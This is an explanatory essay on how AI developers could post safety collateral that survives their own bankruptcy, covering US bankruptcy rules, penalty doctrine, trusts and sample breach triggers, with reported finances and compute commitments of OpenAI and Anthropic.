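# Keeping AI Safety Collateral Out of a Developer's Bankruptcy

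## Why a developer's insolvency threatens its safety collateral

Safety collateral is money, or a third party's promise to pay money, that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer loses if it breaks a safety commitment. The commitment is the developer's own stated promise about how it will test, secure, deploy or halt its models. Typically, the developer sets aside a sum, names a beneficiary entitled to collect it, and agrees in writing on what counts as a breach. Regulators of coal mines, landfills and oil wells have for decades required a similar protection called financial assurance, which is proof, in any form, that money will be available to meet a firm's future obligations.

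The threat of forfeiting money deters a developer only if the beneficiary can still collect when the developer is failing. If a healthy company breaks its promise, it pays the forfeiture and its owners bear the loss. A company near collapse cannot pay all its creditors, and if nobody funded the forfeiture in advance, the beneficiary must compete with them for what is left. Such a company also has the most reason to cut corners. An early release might bring in enough revenue to keep it alive, while two more months of testing might bankrupt it. Its shareholders have little to lose by taking the risk, since their stock is close to worthless either way.

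Economists call the underlying difficulty the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article of that name by Steven Shavell. A firm with assets A that causes harm H can pay at most A, even if H is larger. If it spends x on precautions and the chance of harm is then p(x), a firm that cares only about its own costs will minimize x + p(x) · min(H, A). So a developer with $10 billion that could cause $100 billion of damage chooses its precautions as if the damage were $10 billion. Safety collateral can't increase the firm's assets, but it can ensure that the firm loses a fixed amount if it breaks its promise, even if no harm has occurred.

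How much the collateral deters a breach depends on the size of the forfeiture F, the chance q that somebody detects and proves the breach, and the fraction r of the forfeiture that the beneficiary receives. The expected penalty is q · r · F, and bankruptcy law affects r. Even this overstates the pressure on an insolvent company's shareholders, because whatever the company pays out comes at the expense of its other creditors. Collateral that creditors can't reach still has some deterrent effect in insolvency, because the developer gets it back by keeping its promise, and the refund is valuable to whoever controls the company by then, including lenders.

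### How a corporate bankruptcy runs

An American company that files for bankruptcy usually does so under chapter 7 or chapter 11 of the federal Bankruptcy Code. In chapter 7, a trustee takes over, sells the company's assets and distributes the proceeds. In chapter 11, the existing management usually stays on as "debtor in possession", with most of a trustee's powers. It keeps the business running while it negotiates a plan to pay creditors part of their claims, often in shares of the reorganized company. Large companies tend to begin in chapter 11 even when they expect to sell everything. A company that files voluntarily does not have to prove that it is insolvent.

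A bankruptcy filing creates an estate, which under section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code includes every interest the debtor has in property at that moment, wherever the property is and whoever holds it. A bank account the developer has labelled "safety reserve" goes into the estate like any other account. If somebody else holds the money, the estate may still have an interest in it, such as a right to a refund, and much of the law of safety collateral concerns how far that interest extends.

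Filing also triggers the automatic stay under section 362, which bars creditors from suing the debtor, seizing its property or enforcing their liens. The stay has exceptions, including one for governments enforcing health and safety law, but a beneficiary who seeks only payment from the debtor will normally have to file a claim and wait, quite possibly for years.

The estate can also recover some transfers made before the bankruptcy. One kind is a preference, a transfer made shortly before bankruptcy to a creditor for an existing debt. Another is a constructive fraudulent transfer, in which a financially weak debtor received too little for what it transferred. A developer that posts its collateral only once creditors have started to worry gives them an argument for undoing the transfer. They will have the means to make that argument, because in a chapter 11 case the estate pays the lawyers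 for a committee of unsecured creditors. The United States Trustee, a Justice Department official, appoints the committee, ordinarily from among the creditors with the largest claims.

What remains goes out in a fixed order.

| Rank | Who | At a failed AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Secured creditors | Holders of liens, up to the value of the property under the lien | A lender with a lien on chips |
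| Administrative claims | The costs of the bankruptcy itself | Lawyers; cloud capacity used after the filing |
| Priority claims | Debts that Congress has favored | Recent wages up to a cap; many taxes |
| General unsecured creditors | Everyone else with a claim | Suppliers, people with court judgments, the beneficiary of an unfunded safety promise |
| Equity | The owners | Shareholders |

In chapter 7, each rank must be paid in full before the next receives anything, and creditors of the same rank share in proportion to their claims. Chapter 11 allows more bargaining, but unsecured creditors who vote against a plan can generally insist on being paid in full before shareholders keep anything on account of their old shares.

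Under section 726 of the Bankruptcy Code, a chapter 7 claim for a fine, penalty or forfeiture ranks below the claims of general unsecured creditors if it does not compensate the holder for an actual financial loss. A sum that a developer forfeits merely for skipping a safety test closely resembles such a claim.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic hold and owe

Google and Meta develop AI inside companies with other large businesses, and xAI has merged with SpaceX. Among independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic have by far the largest publicly known finances, and in late 2026 their financial positions look quite different.

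Reports of OpenAI's third-quarter loss differ because some leave out stock-based pay. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* gives an operating loss of $10.9 billion, based on investor documents seen by the Wall Street Journal. The Financial Times figure, which TechCentral.ie relayed, was about $13.5 billion. The smaller figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. It is more useful to a creditor because paying employees in shares does not use up cash.

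Cash burn is an even more useful measure. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information. Its forecast early in the year was $25 billion and then $57 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). The 2026 figure has nearly doubled, but the two-year total has risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion, so the company is so far mostly spending the money sooner. However, the 2027 figure depends on revenue tripling to $105 billion. At $40 billion a year, the company would burn more than $3 billion in each month that a safety halt held back a product, and more if that product was supposed to supply some of the new revenue.

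Investors have become harder to persuade. OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had received about $11 billion by 6 November, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). By the start of December the total was around $15 billion and the round was still open, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Tom's Hardware France's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). The company has also postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027, and it has no credit rating, which makes borrowing expensive.

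None of this makes OpenAI insolvent. A company is insolvent when its debts exceed the fair value of its property or, under another common test, when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due. OpenAI held more than $100 billion in liquid funds at the end of September, according to AWP's *Presse* (2026), citing The Information. That is enough for roughly two years at the projected burn rate without new funding. OpenAI had no debt on 31 March, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). High burn matters to a beneficiary because it shows how quickly OpenAI's position could change if investors stopped funding the company.

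Anthropic replenished its cash in November, when its Nasdaq listing raised $81.3 billion, about $2 billion of which went to existing shareholders. Seven technology companies also agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock. The company expected about $104.8 billion from the two deals after fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). It already had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September, according to figures from its amended prospectus in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The larger figure of $146.6 billion in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) includes an available credit line. A cautious beneficiary would leave the credit line out, since banks can usually refuse to lend once the borrower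 is in default.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of it reflected the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments as the company became more valuable. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Anthropic attributed the change mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity bought at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the nine months, according to ynet's (2026) report on the prospectus.

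Anthropic's legal form does not set money aside for safety either. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. That duty affects what directors may decide, but it gives no outsider a claim on any particular asset and does not change the order of payment in bankruptcy.

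### How compute contracts become claims

The more serious long-term exposure is in contracts for compute, the chips and data center capacity developers use to train and run their models. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business through April 2036. According to Mint's *Explained*, it must pay the difference if it uses less, and it cannot cancel unless Amazon commits a material breach. Its contract with Google has similar terms. Anthropic has also taken on about $161 billion of largely non-cancelable equipment leases connected with the chipmaker Broadcom, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

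Published totals for these commitments range from $518 billion to $901 billion. The lowest comes from a confidential draft prospectus in September, in which Anthropic classed about 80 percent of the sum as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. MarketWatch then estimated up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions that this figure mixes firm commitments with potential spending. Anthropic's own figure was $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion about a week later. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion of the latest total by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Only about $70 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, and the company could pay that from cash in hand.

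Anthropic's ability to pay for its largest deals in later years depends on growth. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that the five largest would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered the capacity. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October. Revenue had grown roughly twelvefold in a year and may well exceed the cost of these deals, but if growth stalled, Anthropic would be left with contracts that only a much bigger company could afford.

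Bankruptcy can turn a purchase commitment into a debt. Before then it is not one, because the supplier still has to deliver something in return. Under section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code, the debtor may either assume a continuing contract, which means paying any arrears and performing it, or reject it. The law treats rejection as a breach that occurred just before the bankruptcy filing, so the supplier's damages become a general unsecured claim. If a developer had spent $30 billion of a $110 billion minimum and then rejected the contract, the supplier's claim would start at $80 billion.

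The supplier's claim would probably shrink, because a court will ordinarily deduct the costs the supplier saves by not providing the capacity and what it can earn by renting that capacity to someone else. But a large AI developer is most likely to fail in a slump, when other developers are also shedding capacity and rents are low, so this deduction shrinks just when it is needed. The Bankruptcy Code limits a landlord's claim for future rent on real property to roughly one to three years' worth, but it sets no such limit for cloud contracts or chip leases. A court might treat some of the chip leases as disguised loans, which would make the lessor a secured creditor up to the value of the chips and an unsecured creditor for the rest.

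Not every reported commitment would become a claim in bankruptcy, either. In the September draft, Anthropic's deal with xAI was worth up to $84.5 billion but was largely cancelable on 90 days' notice. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns* (2026) reports a commitment of up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI unit in the later filing. If the enlarged deal kept the cancellation term, most of that sum would never become a claim.

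OpenAI's exposure is harder to determine. Dina describes about $665 billion of purchase commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet. The Decoder, drawing on the same original outlet, gives $665 billion as the total OpenAI expects to spend on training and running models through 2030. A spending forecast creates no claims. TechCentral.ie calls the company's spending commitments non-binding. OpenAI has not published a prospectus that would settle the question, so anyone designing collateral for it would need to see the contracts.

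Even a fraction of these sums would severely dilute a safety claim. Suppose a developer has $20 billion left after the secured, administrative and priority claims, and owes $10 billion in unsecured debts, including a $1 billion safety forfeiture that ranks equally with the rest. It can pay everyone in full. If it then rejects compute contracts and the suppliers are left with $90 billion in damages, the $20 billion has to cover $100 billion. Every unsecured creditor gets 20 cents on the dollar, so the beneficiary of the forfeiture receives $200 million instead of $1 billion.

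The suppliers would also vote on any chapter 11 plan. A class of creditors accepts a plan only if those voting for it hold at least two-thirds of the voting claims by value and more than half by number. A single cloud company with over a third of the value can therefore block its class's acceptance, and it would be an obvious candidate for the creditors' committee. Creditors with that much influence would have good reason to examine a few billion dollars that the debtor had put out of their reach.

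### What AI law and policy offer so far

Most proposals to make developers show that they can pay have involved insurance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued for compulsory liability insurance, together with punitive damages for risks too large to insure. Such insurance directly addresses the judgment-proof problem because it adds the insurer's assets to the developer's. But it pays only for harm, so if a developer skips a promised test and no harm results, the policy pays nothing.

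The word "bond" covers two different ideas. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Daniel Reti and Weil proposed catastrophe bonds for AI, modeled on those insurers use for hurricanes. Outside investors put up the money, earn interest on it, and lose it if a defined disaster happens. The risk affects the developer through the interest rate that investors demand. An assurance bond is the developer's own deposit, at stake from the start. Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed one for environmental hazards in 1990, under which a firm deposits the estimated cost of the worst-case damage and recovers the money as it shows that the damage will not occur. Safety collateral is a kind of assurance bond, which the developer forfeits if it breaks its promise.

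No law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require frontier AI developers to post safety collateral, and no developer appears to have announced posting any. Pending bills are harder to rule out, because American state legislatures consider hundreds of AI bills and one with a bonding clause could sit in committee largely unnoticed.

Two California statutes each partly resemble a safety collateral requirement. Section 38750 of the Vehicle Code requires a manufacturer testing autonomous vehicles on public roads to have $5 million in insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance. This is true financial assurance for an AI product, but it covers injury claims, the amount is tiny, and the self-insurance option lets a company rely on its own solvency. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, is closer in subject. It requires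 large developers to publish a safety framework and sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for departing from it. OpenAI took in about that much revenue every thirteen minutes in the third quarter. The state would also collect after the event, from whatever the developer had left, and in chapter 7 it would be paid after the ordinary creditors.

### Four forms of collateral

A developer that wanted to do better could use an instrument that environmental regulators already accept. The simplest is the self-bond, the firm's own promise to pay, which a regulator accepts in place of outside security. It costs almost nothing while the firm is healthy, but in bankruptcy it is at best a general unsecured claim, as coal regulators found when mining companies with large self-bonds filed for chapter 11.

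With a funded trust, the developer gives money to a trustee, who holds it for the beneficiary and returns it if the developer keeps its promise. This is a great improvement because the money exists and somebody else controls it. However, any interest the developer has kept in the money enters its bankruptcy estate, and it is unclear how large that interest is. The full sum also sits idle, although this might matter little to a developer that has just completed a stock offering. For example, $2 billion would be about 2 percent of what Anthropic expected to receive in November.

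A letter of credit replaces the developer's promise to pay with a bank's. The bank agrees to pay a beneficiary who presents specified documents, such as a certificate that a breach has occurred, and then seeks repayment from the developer. The bank now bears the risk of the developer's insolvency, so it will charge a fee and may well demand collateral of its own.

Under a surety bond, a surety company promises to pay or perform if the developer, called the principal, defaults. This too puts a solvent third party behind the commitment, and it usually ties up less of the developer's cash than a trust would. But the surety owes nothing unless the developer has actually defaulted, and if it doubts that, it can investigate and refuse to pay, whereas a bank looks only at the documents.

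Lawyers call an arrangement bankruptcy-remote when the debtor's bankruptcy is unlikely to reach the asset, though it still could. Trusts, letters of credit and surety bonds can all be bankruptcy-remote if the parties draft them well and fund them early, but any of them can lose that status.

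## Writing the obligation that the collateral secures

Each of these instruments secures an obligation, so the developer and the beneficiary have to write the obligation before they choose an instrument. Under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law that governs liens on most business property, a security interest secures payment or performance of an obligation. Without one, a lien on the developer's bank account has nothing to secure, and a surety has no default to cover. A bank would still pay on a letter of credit, but the developer's estate could then sue the beneficiary for taking money it wasn't owed.

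The Bankruptcy Code defines a debt as liability on a claim, and a claim as essentially a right to payment. Under section 502(b)(1), the court disallows a claim that the holder could not have enforced against the debtor under a contract or other law. A beneficiary therefore needs an enforceable right against the developer before its rank among the creditors matters.

### Whether a published safety policy is a debt

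A company that posts a safety policy on its website makes no promise to anyone in particular and usually gets nothing in return, so it has probably not made a contract. If the company is also free to rewrite the policy whenever it likes, contract lawyers would call the promise illusory, because the company has not limited what it can do later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, shows how much such a promise can change. Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed to safety measures that would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The rewrite that took effect on 24 February separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It says its new Frontier Safety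 Roadmap contains public goals, "not hard commitments". By 8 July, Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy.

Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. That may well be right, but suppose Anthropic had posted $2 billion in 2025 as collateral for its commitment to follow "our Responsible Scaling Policy". If that phrase referred to whatever version was current, Anthropic could have released itself from the most demanding part by publishing a new version. If it referred to the text of 14 May 2025, Anthropic would have needed the beneficiary's consent to change the obligation, and the beneficiary could have asked for something in exchange.

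Even a frozen text may be too vague to breach. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. These scores predate the February rewrite, and they measure how complete a framework is, not whether anyone could enforce it. The wording matters more to a beneficiary, and most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can decide against one without breaking its promise.

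Anthropic's current policy has a similar weakness as a basis for collateral. Its threshold for AI systems that automate research is met if Anthropic itself determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that automation has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. A beneficiary shouldn't let the developer make that determination, just as a lender wouldn't let a borrower decide whether it was in default.

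State law can turn part of a voluntary framework into a duty. Since the start of 2026, SB 53 has required a large frontier developer to comply with the framework it publishes, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The developer still chooses what the framework contains, and it can make a material change if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is also legally unclear what counts as a violation. Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, so the statute creates no debt to a private beneficiary.

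The duty may also attach to a less familiar document. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that a separate Frontier Compliance Framework would be its compliance document for SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would stay voluntary. If an agreement referred only to "the developer's safety framework", the parties would end up arguing about which document they meant.

Negligence law offers another way to give a voluntary standard legal force. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that American courts can already use such standards to decide what reasonable care requires. This helps people injured by a careless developer, but they must prove the injury and its cause, and they hold an ordinary unsecured claim if the developer goes bankrupt. To collect for a skipped test even if no one was injured, a beneficiary needs a contract or statute that requires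 payment.

### Choosing the beneficiary

A regulator is the usual beneficiary of financial assurance for mines and landfills. It can inspect and is likely to outlast the developer. For a voluntary commitment, though, an agency would need legal authority to accept the collateral and the political will to collect it. A payment to a government for breaking a rule also closely resembles a fine, which is a disadvantage in chapter 7.

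The developer could instead name an independent trustee or a nonprofit institute that tests AI models. Such a body can accept a duty to enforce the agreement, and its directors need not worry about the next election. But a breach may cost the body nothing. The parties can address this by giving it work to do after a breach, such as paying for the tests that the developer skipped and monitoring the model in use, so that it has expenses to recover.

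Other developers could have the most obvious losses from a breach. If several companies agree to hold back a kind of model until it passes certain tests, a company that releases one early takes customers from those that wait. Anthropic's policy already includes commitments that depend on competitors doing the same, so a reciprocal promise is plausible. But rivals have a motive to allege breaches that never happened, and an agreement among competitors about when to release products risks an antitrust lawsuit. An independent institute is probably the better choice until a legislature gives the job to a regulator.

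### Defining and certifying a breach

The agreement should include the full, unredacted text of the commitment as an annex, which the developer can change only with the beneficiary's written consent. A link to the public version is not enough, because SB 53 allows developers to redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The beneficiary should keep its own copy of the unredacted text, since the statute requires the developer to retain the redacted information for only five years.

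The annex should describe events that an outsider can observe. If it says "The developer will test its models adequately," experts could disagree about whether the developer has complied. Compliance is easier to check if it says "The developer will not release the model to customers until the evaluator has delivered a signed report," because that requires only comparing two dates. But the developer could then obtain the report, ignore its findings and release a dangerous model without forfeiting anything. The parties could also require a passing result, but then they must define a pass, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. The parties can avoid part of this problem by agreeing on who will choose the tests and the passing score for each new model, rather than specifying the tests in the contract.

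A third party should certify any breach, because the developer and the beneficiary both have money at stake. The agreement should name an evaluator and a substitute, give them access to the models and records, set a deadline for their decision, and require payment in advance. An evaluator with unpaid bills becomes an unsecured creditor when the developer files for bankruptcy, and may stop work.

The parties should also decide what happens if no certificate arrives. If the money returns to the developer by default, a developer in trouble can get it back by obstructing the evaluator until the deadline passes. It is safer to return the money only when the evaluator certifies compliance. The developer's officers might also sign a quarterly compliance statement. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the statutory framework, so an officer who signed one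 would expose the company to legal risk. The statute does excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Setting the amount and the refund

The sum that would deter a breach is usually much larger than the beneficiary's loss. Suppose a breach causes an institute to lose $200 million, because it has to spend $20 million on the missing tests, $60 million on a year of monitoring and $120 million on responding to incidents. OpenAI would use up more than $6 billion during a two-month delay at its projected burn rate for 2027. A forfeiture of $2 billion might affect its decision whether to breach, but it would exceed the institute's loss by $1.8 billion.

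A developer that keeps its promise should get the money back. Sending the money to charity in every case would keep it from creditors but remove the developer's reason to comply. If the developer files for bankruptcy, the estate generally takes the right to a refund with the conditions already attached. The agreement should therefore make the refund conditional on compliance from the start and set an end date. If the developer closes, the last condition could be that the evaluator certifies that its model weights (the numerical parameters needed to run its models) have been securely transferred or destroyed.

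### How the law treats penalties

American courts will enforce a sum that the parties fixed in advance, known as liquidated damages, if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to measure. They will not enforce a sum whose purpose is to punish. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, applies the same limit to bonds, so the beneficiary cannot collect any part of the stated sum that exceeds the loss.

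In Nevada, a party challenging a liquidated damages clause must show that the sum is disproportionate to the actual damages. In California, a party challenging such a clause in a business contract must show that it was unreasonable in the circumstances when the parties signed. California's rule is better for safety collateral because the beneficiary can defend the clause with a written estimate of damages made at signing, even if the breach turns out to be harmless.

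English law is more generous. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court stopped focusing on estimated loss and asked instead whether the sum is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance. It upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park, although the operator had lost nothing. An institute that exists to promote safe AI could claim a legitimate interest in a safety test.

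Courts have also given governments more latitude when a statute sets the sum. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), a railroad gave Rhode Island $100,000 in security for its promise to finish a line, then went bankrupt without finishing it. The U.S. Supreme Court let the state keep the whole sum without proving a loss. The case closely matches safety collateral, but it is almost a century older than the present Bankruptcy Code, which is much less favorable to penalties.

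Section 726(a)(4), in the U.S. Code's *Distribution of property of the estate*, gives a penalty a low rank in chapter 7 except to the extent that it compensates for "actual pecuniary loss suffered by the holder". A loss to the public at large doesn't count, so the choice of beneficiary matters a great deal. According to the Senate report on the section, the holder of a pure penalty claim receives something only if money would otherwise go back to the debtor.

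A lien does not solve the problem. Section 726(a)(4) applies to claims "whether secured or unsecured", and section 724(a) allows the chapter 7 trustee to avoid, or cancel, a lien that secures a penalty. If the institute had a lien on a $2 billion account and a loss of $200 million, it would probably keep $200 million and the trustee would take the remaining $1.8 billion for the other creditors. Creditors could challenge even the $200 million by arguing that the institute took on its expenses voluntarily.

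Renaming the penalty does not help either. *In re Matheson Flight Extenders, Inc* (Lafferty, 2026) concerned a trucking group that owed seven people $14 million in punitive damages for discrimination. The parties settled for a smaller sum, payable in installments, and a chapter 11 plan incorporated the settlement. When the group went bankrupt again, the seven argued that they now held an ordinary contract debt. The Ninth Circuit's bankruptcy appellate panel rejected that argument, holding that a court can look behind a settlement to the true nature of the debt. A court would presumably do the same with a penalty labeled a "safety fee".

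The seven nevertheless won the appeal because the case was in chapter 11. The bankruptcy judge had moved their claim behind the other unsecured claims after confirming the plan. Lafferty held that section 726(a)(4) affects a chapter 11 plan through a comparison the court makes when confirming the plan. Every creditor who votes against the plan must get at least as much as it would get in a chapter 7 liquidation, where the penalties would come last.

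The comparison may change very little. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has $20 billion for $100 billion of unsecured claims, and $1 billion of those claims is a safety forfeiture that is purely a penalty. In chapter 7, the other creditors would share the $20 billion among $99 billion of claims and get 20.2 cents on the dollar. If a chapter 11 plan preserved more of the business and distributed $21 billion, it could pay everyone, including the beneficiary, 21 cents. The other creditors would still do better than in chapter 7, so the plan would pass. Concurring in Matheson, Judge Spraker worked through the figures and found that the plan there passed in the same way.

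A beneficiary should not rely too heavily on this. Creditors can threaten to convert the case to chapter 7, where the forfeiture claim would receive nothing. They can also ask the court to lower the claim's rank through equitable subordination under section 510(c). The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Categorical Subordination Still Kicking* explains that, under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Noland* (1996), judges cannot subordinate a claim merely because it is a penalty, since that decision belongs to Congress. But they can still subordinate a claim on the facts of a particular case, and the panel sent the Matheson dispute back for the bankruptcy judge to consider doing so. Some courts in New York and Delaware, where large companies often file, have been more willing to subordinate punitive claims in chapter 11.

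Section 726 governs only property of the estate, so it does not stop a bank or a surety from paying with its own money. This is a strong reason to prefer a third party's promise to a lien on the developer's account. Contract law's rule against penalties could still give the developer or a surety a defense.

### Clauses triggered by insolvency

American law largely blocks clauses that would pay out the collateral as soon as the developer files for bankruptcy. Under section 541(c)(1), the debtor's interest in property enters the estate even if a clause would forfeit it because of the debtor's insolvency, financial condition or bankruptcy filing. Section 365(e) similarly prevents the other party to most continuing contracts from ending or changing them after the filing solely for one of those reasons. A clause that pays out when the developer's cash falls below six months of spending has the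 same problem, because it too depends on financial condition.

Canadian courts reach a similar result through the anti-deprivation rule. In *Chandos Construction v. Deloitte Restructuring* (2020), a subcontractor had agreed to give up 10 percent of the contract price if it became bankrupt. The Supreme Court of Canada struck out the clause because its effect was to remove value from the estate, and held that the parties' good intentions made no difference. The court added that a party can still protect itself by taking security, buying insurance or getting a third-party guarantee.

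English courts consider the parties' intentions. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court upheld a clause that moved a Lehman Brothers company behind other investors after its default, because the parties had agreed to it in good faith for commercial reasons. A New York bankruptcy judge had refused to enforce the same clause a year earlier. American courts later upheld similar Lehman clauses under an exemption for swaps, a kind of financial contract. Safety collateral would not ordinarily qualify for that exemption.

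A safety breach is a much better trigger, because a developer can commit or avoid one whether or not it is solvent. The parties should be careful with safety triggers that insolvency itself would set off. Suppose a developer forfeits $2 billion if it cuts its safety staff below 200 people. If it makes those cuts because it can no longer pay anybody, its creditors will argue that the real trigger was its financial condition.

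### Three sample triggers

| Trigger | Consequence | Likely result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The developer files for bankruptcy | It forfeits $2 billion | Fails under sections 541(c)(1) and 365(e) |
| The developer's board finds a material departure from the current version of its safety policy | It forfeits $2 billion | The duty may be illusory; if it is binding, most of the sum is probably a penalty |
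| The developer releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations before a named evaluator delivers a signed report on its tests | It owes a testing institute $200 million, which the institute must spend on testing and monitoring that model, returning any surplus | Probably stands |

The third trigger defines the model by the computing threshold in SB 53 and the breach by two dated events. It does not depend on the developer's solvency. The sum is based on an estimate of the institute's costs, which gives the institute a good defense against the argument that the sum is a penalty.

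The third trigger is also the weakest deterrent for a healthy company. Anthropic takes in roughly $220 million a day, so it could pay the $200 million out of one day's revenue. The parties could raise the sum to $2 billion, but most of it would be open to challenge as a penalty unless a statute authorized it.

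## Holding the money in a trust or a separate company

A trust takes the money out of the developer's ownership before anyone alleges a breach, so the beneficiary doesn't have to compete with other creditors or accept the low rank that section 726 gives to penalties. But this works only if the developer has really given up the money, and a developer that hopes to get $2 billion back will want to keep some control over it.

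### Why trust property stays outside the estate

A trust splits the ownership of property between a trustee and a beneficiary. The trustee holds legal title, which lets it sign for the account and sell investments. The beneficiary holds the equitable interest, which is the right to benefit from the property. The settlor is the person who put the money into the trust.

A developer's bankruptcy estate takes only the developer's own legal and equitable interests. If the developer holds property in trust for someone else, section 541(d) of the Bankruptcy Code gives the estate the developer's legal title but not the beneficiary's equitable interest. If an outside bank is the trustee, the developer doesn't have legal title, so the estate gets only the rights the developer kept, such as a right to a refund.

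In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Begier v. IRS* (1990), a trust kept a bankruptcy estate from recovering payments. American International Airways had fallen behind on taxes that it withheld from wages and collected from passengers, which the tax code treats as held in trust for the government. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ordered the airline to keep the money in a separate account. The airline put too little in the account, so it paid the IRS $695,000 from that account and $946,434 from its general funds. After the airline went bankrupt, the official running its estate tried to recover as preferences the payments made in the 90 days before the filing. The Court held that the estate can recover only property that would otherwise have belonged to it. The airline had held the tax money in trust, so the IRS could keep all of it.

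The payments from general funds were the difficult part because nobody could tell which dollars in those accounts belonged to the government. The IRS won because the tax code creates a trust in an amount of money rather than in particular dollars, and because the legislative history supported a lenient way of tracing it. An ordinary trust does not exist until the settlor identifies the property. Justice Scalia, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, wrote that even Congress could not create a trust without identified property. Unless a legislature creates a similar trust for safety collateral, a beneficiary will have to identify a particular fund.

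### Why a reserved or pledged account does not

An account that the developer merely labels "safety reserve" isn't a trust, because the developer could spend the money at any time and no one else has an equitable interest in it.

Pledging the account protects the beneficiary better than labeling it, but the developer still owns the money. The pledge gives the beneficiary a lien on the account, making it a secured creditor. If the developer files for bankruptcy, the automatic stay prevents the beneficiary from taking the money. The developer can ask the court for permission under section 363 to spend the money, provided it protects the beneficiary in some other way. It might offer a replacement lien on its chips, which would be a poor substitute for cash during a slump in AI.

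Even a creditor that takes property before the bankruptcy filing may have to return it. In *United States v. Whiting Pools, Inc.* (1983), the IRS had seized a swimming pool company's property for unpaid taxes the day before the company filed. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the IRS had to return the property because the company still owned it and needed it to reorganize. The Court also noted that Congress had "plainly excluded" from the bankruptcy estate property that a debtor holds in trust for others.

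Creditors may argue that a safety trust is really a pledge, because Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code covers any transaction that creates a security interest by contract, whatever the parties call it, and a fund that the developer recovers by keeping its promise resembles security for a debt. The parties can reduce this risk by giving the trustee real duties, such as paying for tests and monitoring, and by leaving the developer no power over the fund. They can also include a backup lien on any interest that a court finds the developer has kept. If the court rejected the trust, the beneficiary would at least be a secured creditor, although the chapter 7 trustee could still challenge the lien to the extent that it secured a penalty.

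### How commingling defeats a trust

A valid trust can fail in practice if somebody mixes its money with other money. The beneficiary then has to trace its share, and courts often use the lowest intermediate balance rule, which limits the claim to the lowest balance the mixed account reached after the trust money went in. Suppose a developer holds $2 billion in trust but keeps it in its main operating account. The balance falls to $300 million in March, the developer raises $6 billion from investors in April, and it files for bankruptcy in June. The beneficiary can trace at most $300 million, because the rest of the trust money was gone by March and the money added in April came from investors.

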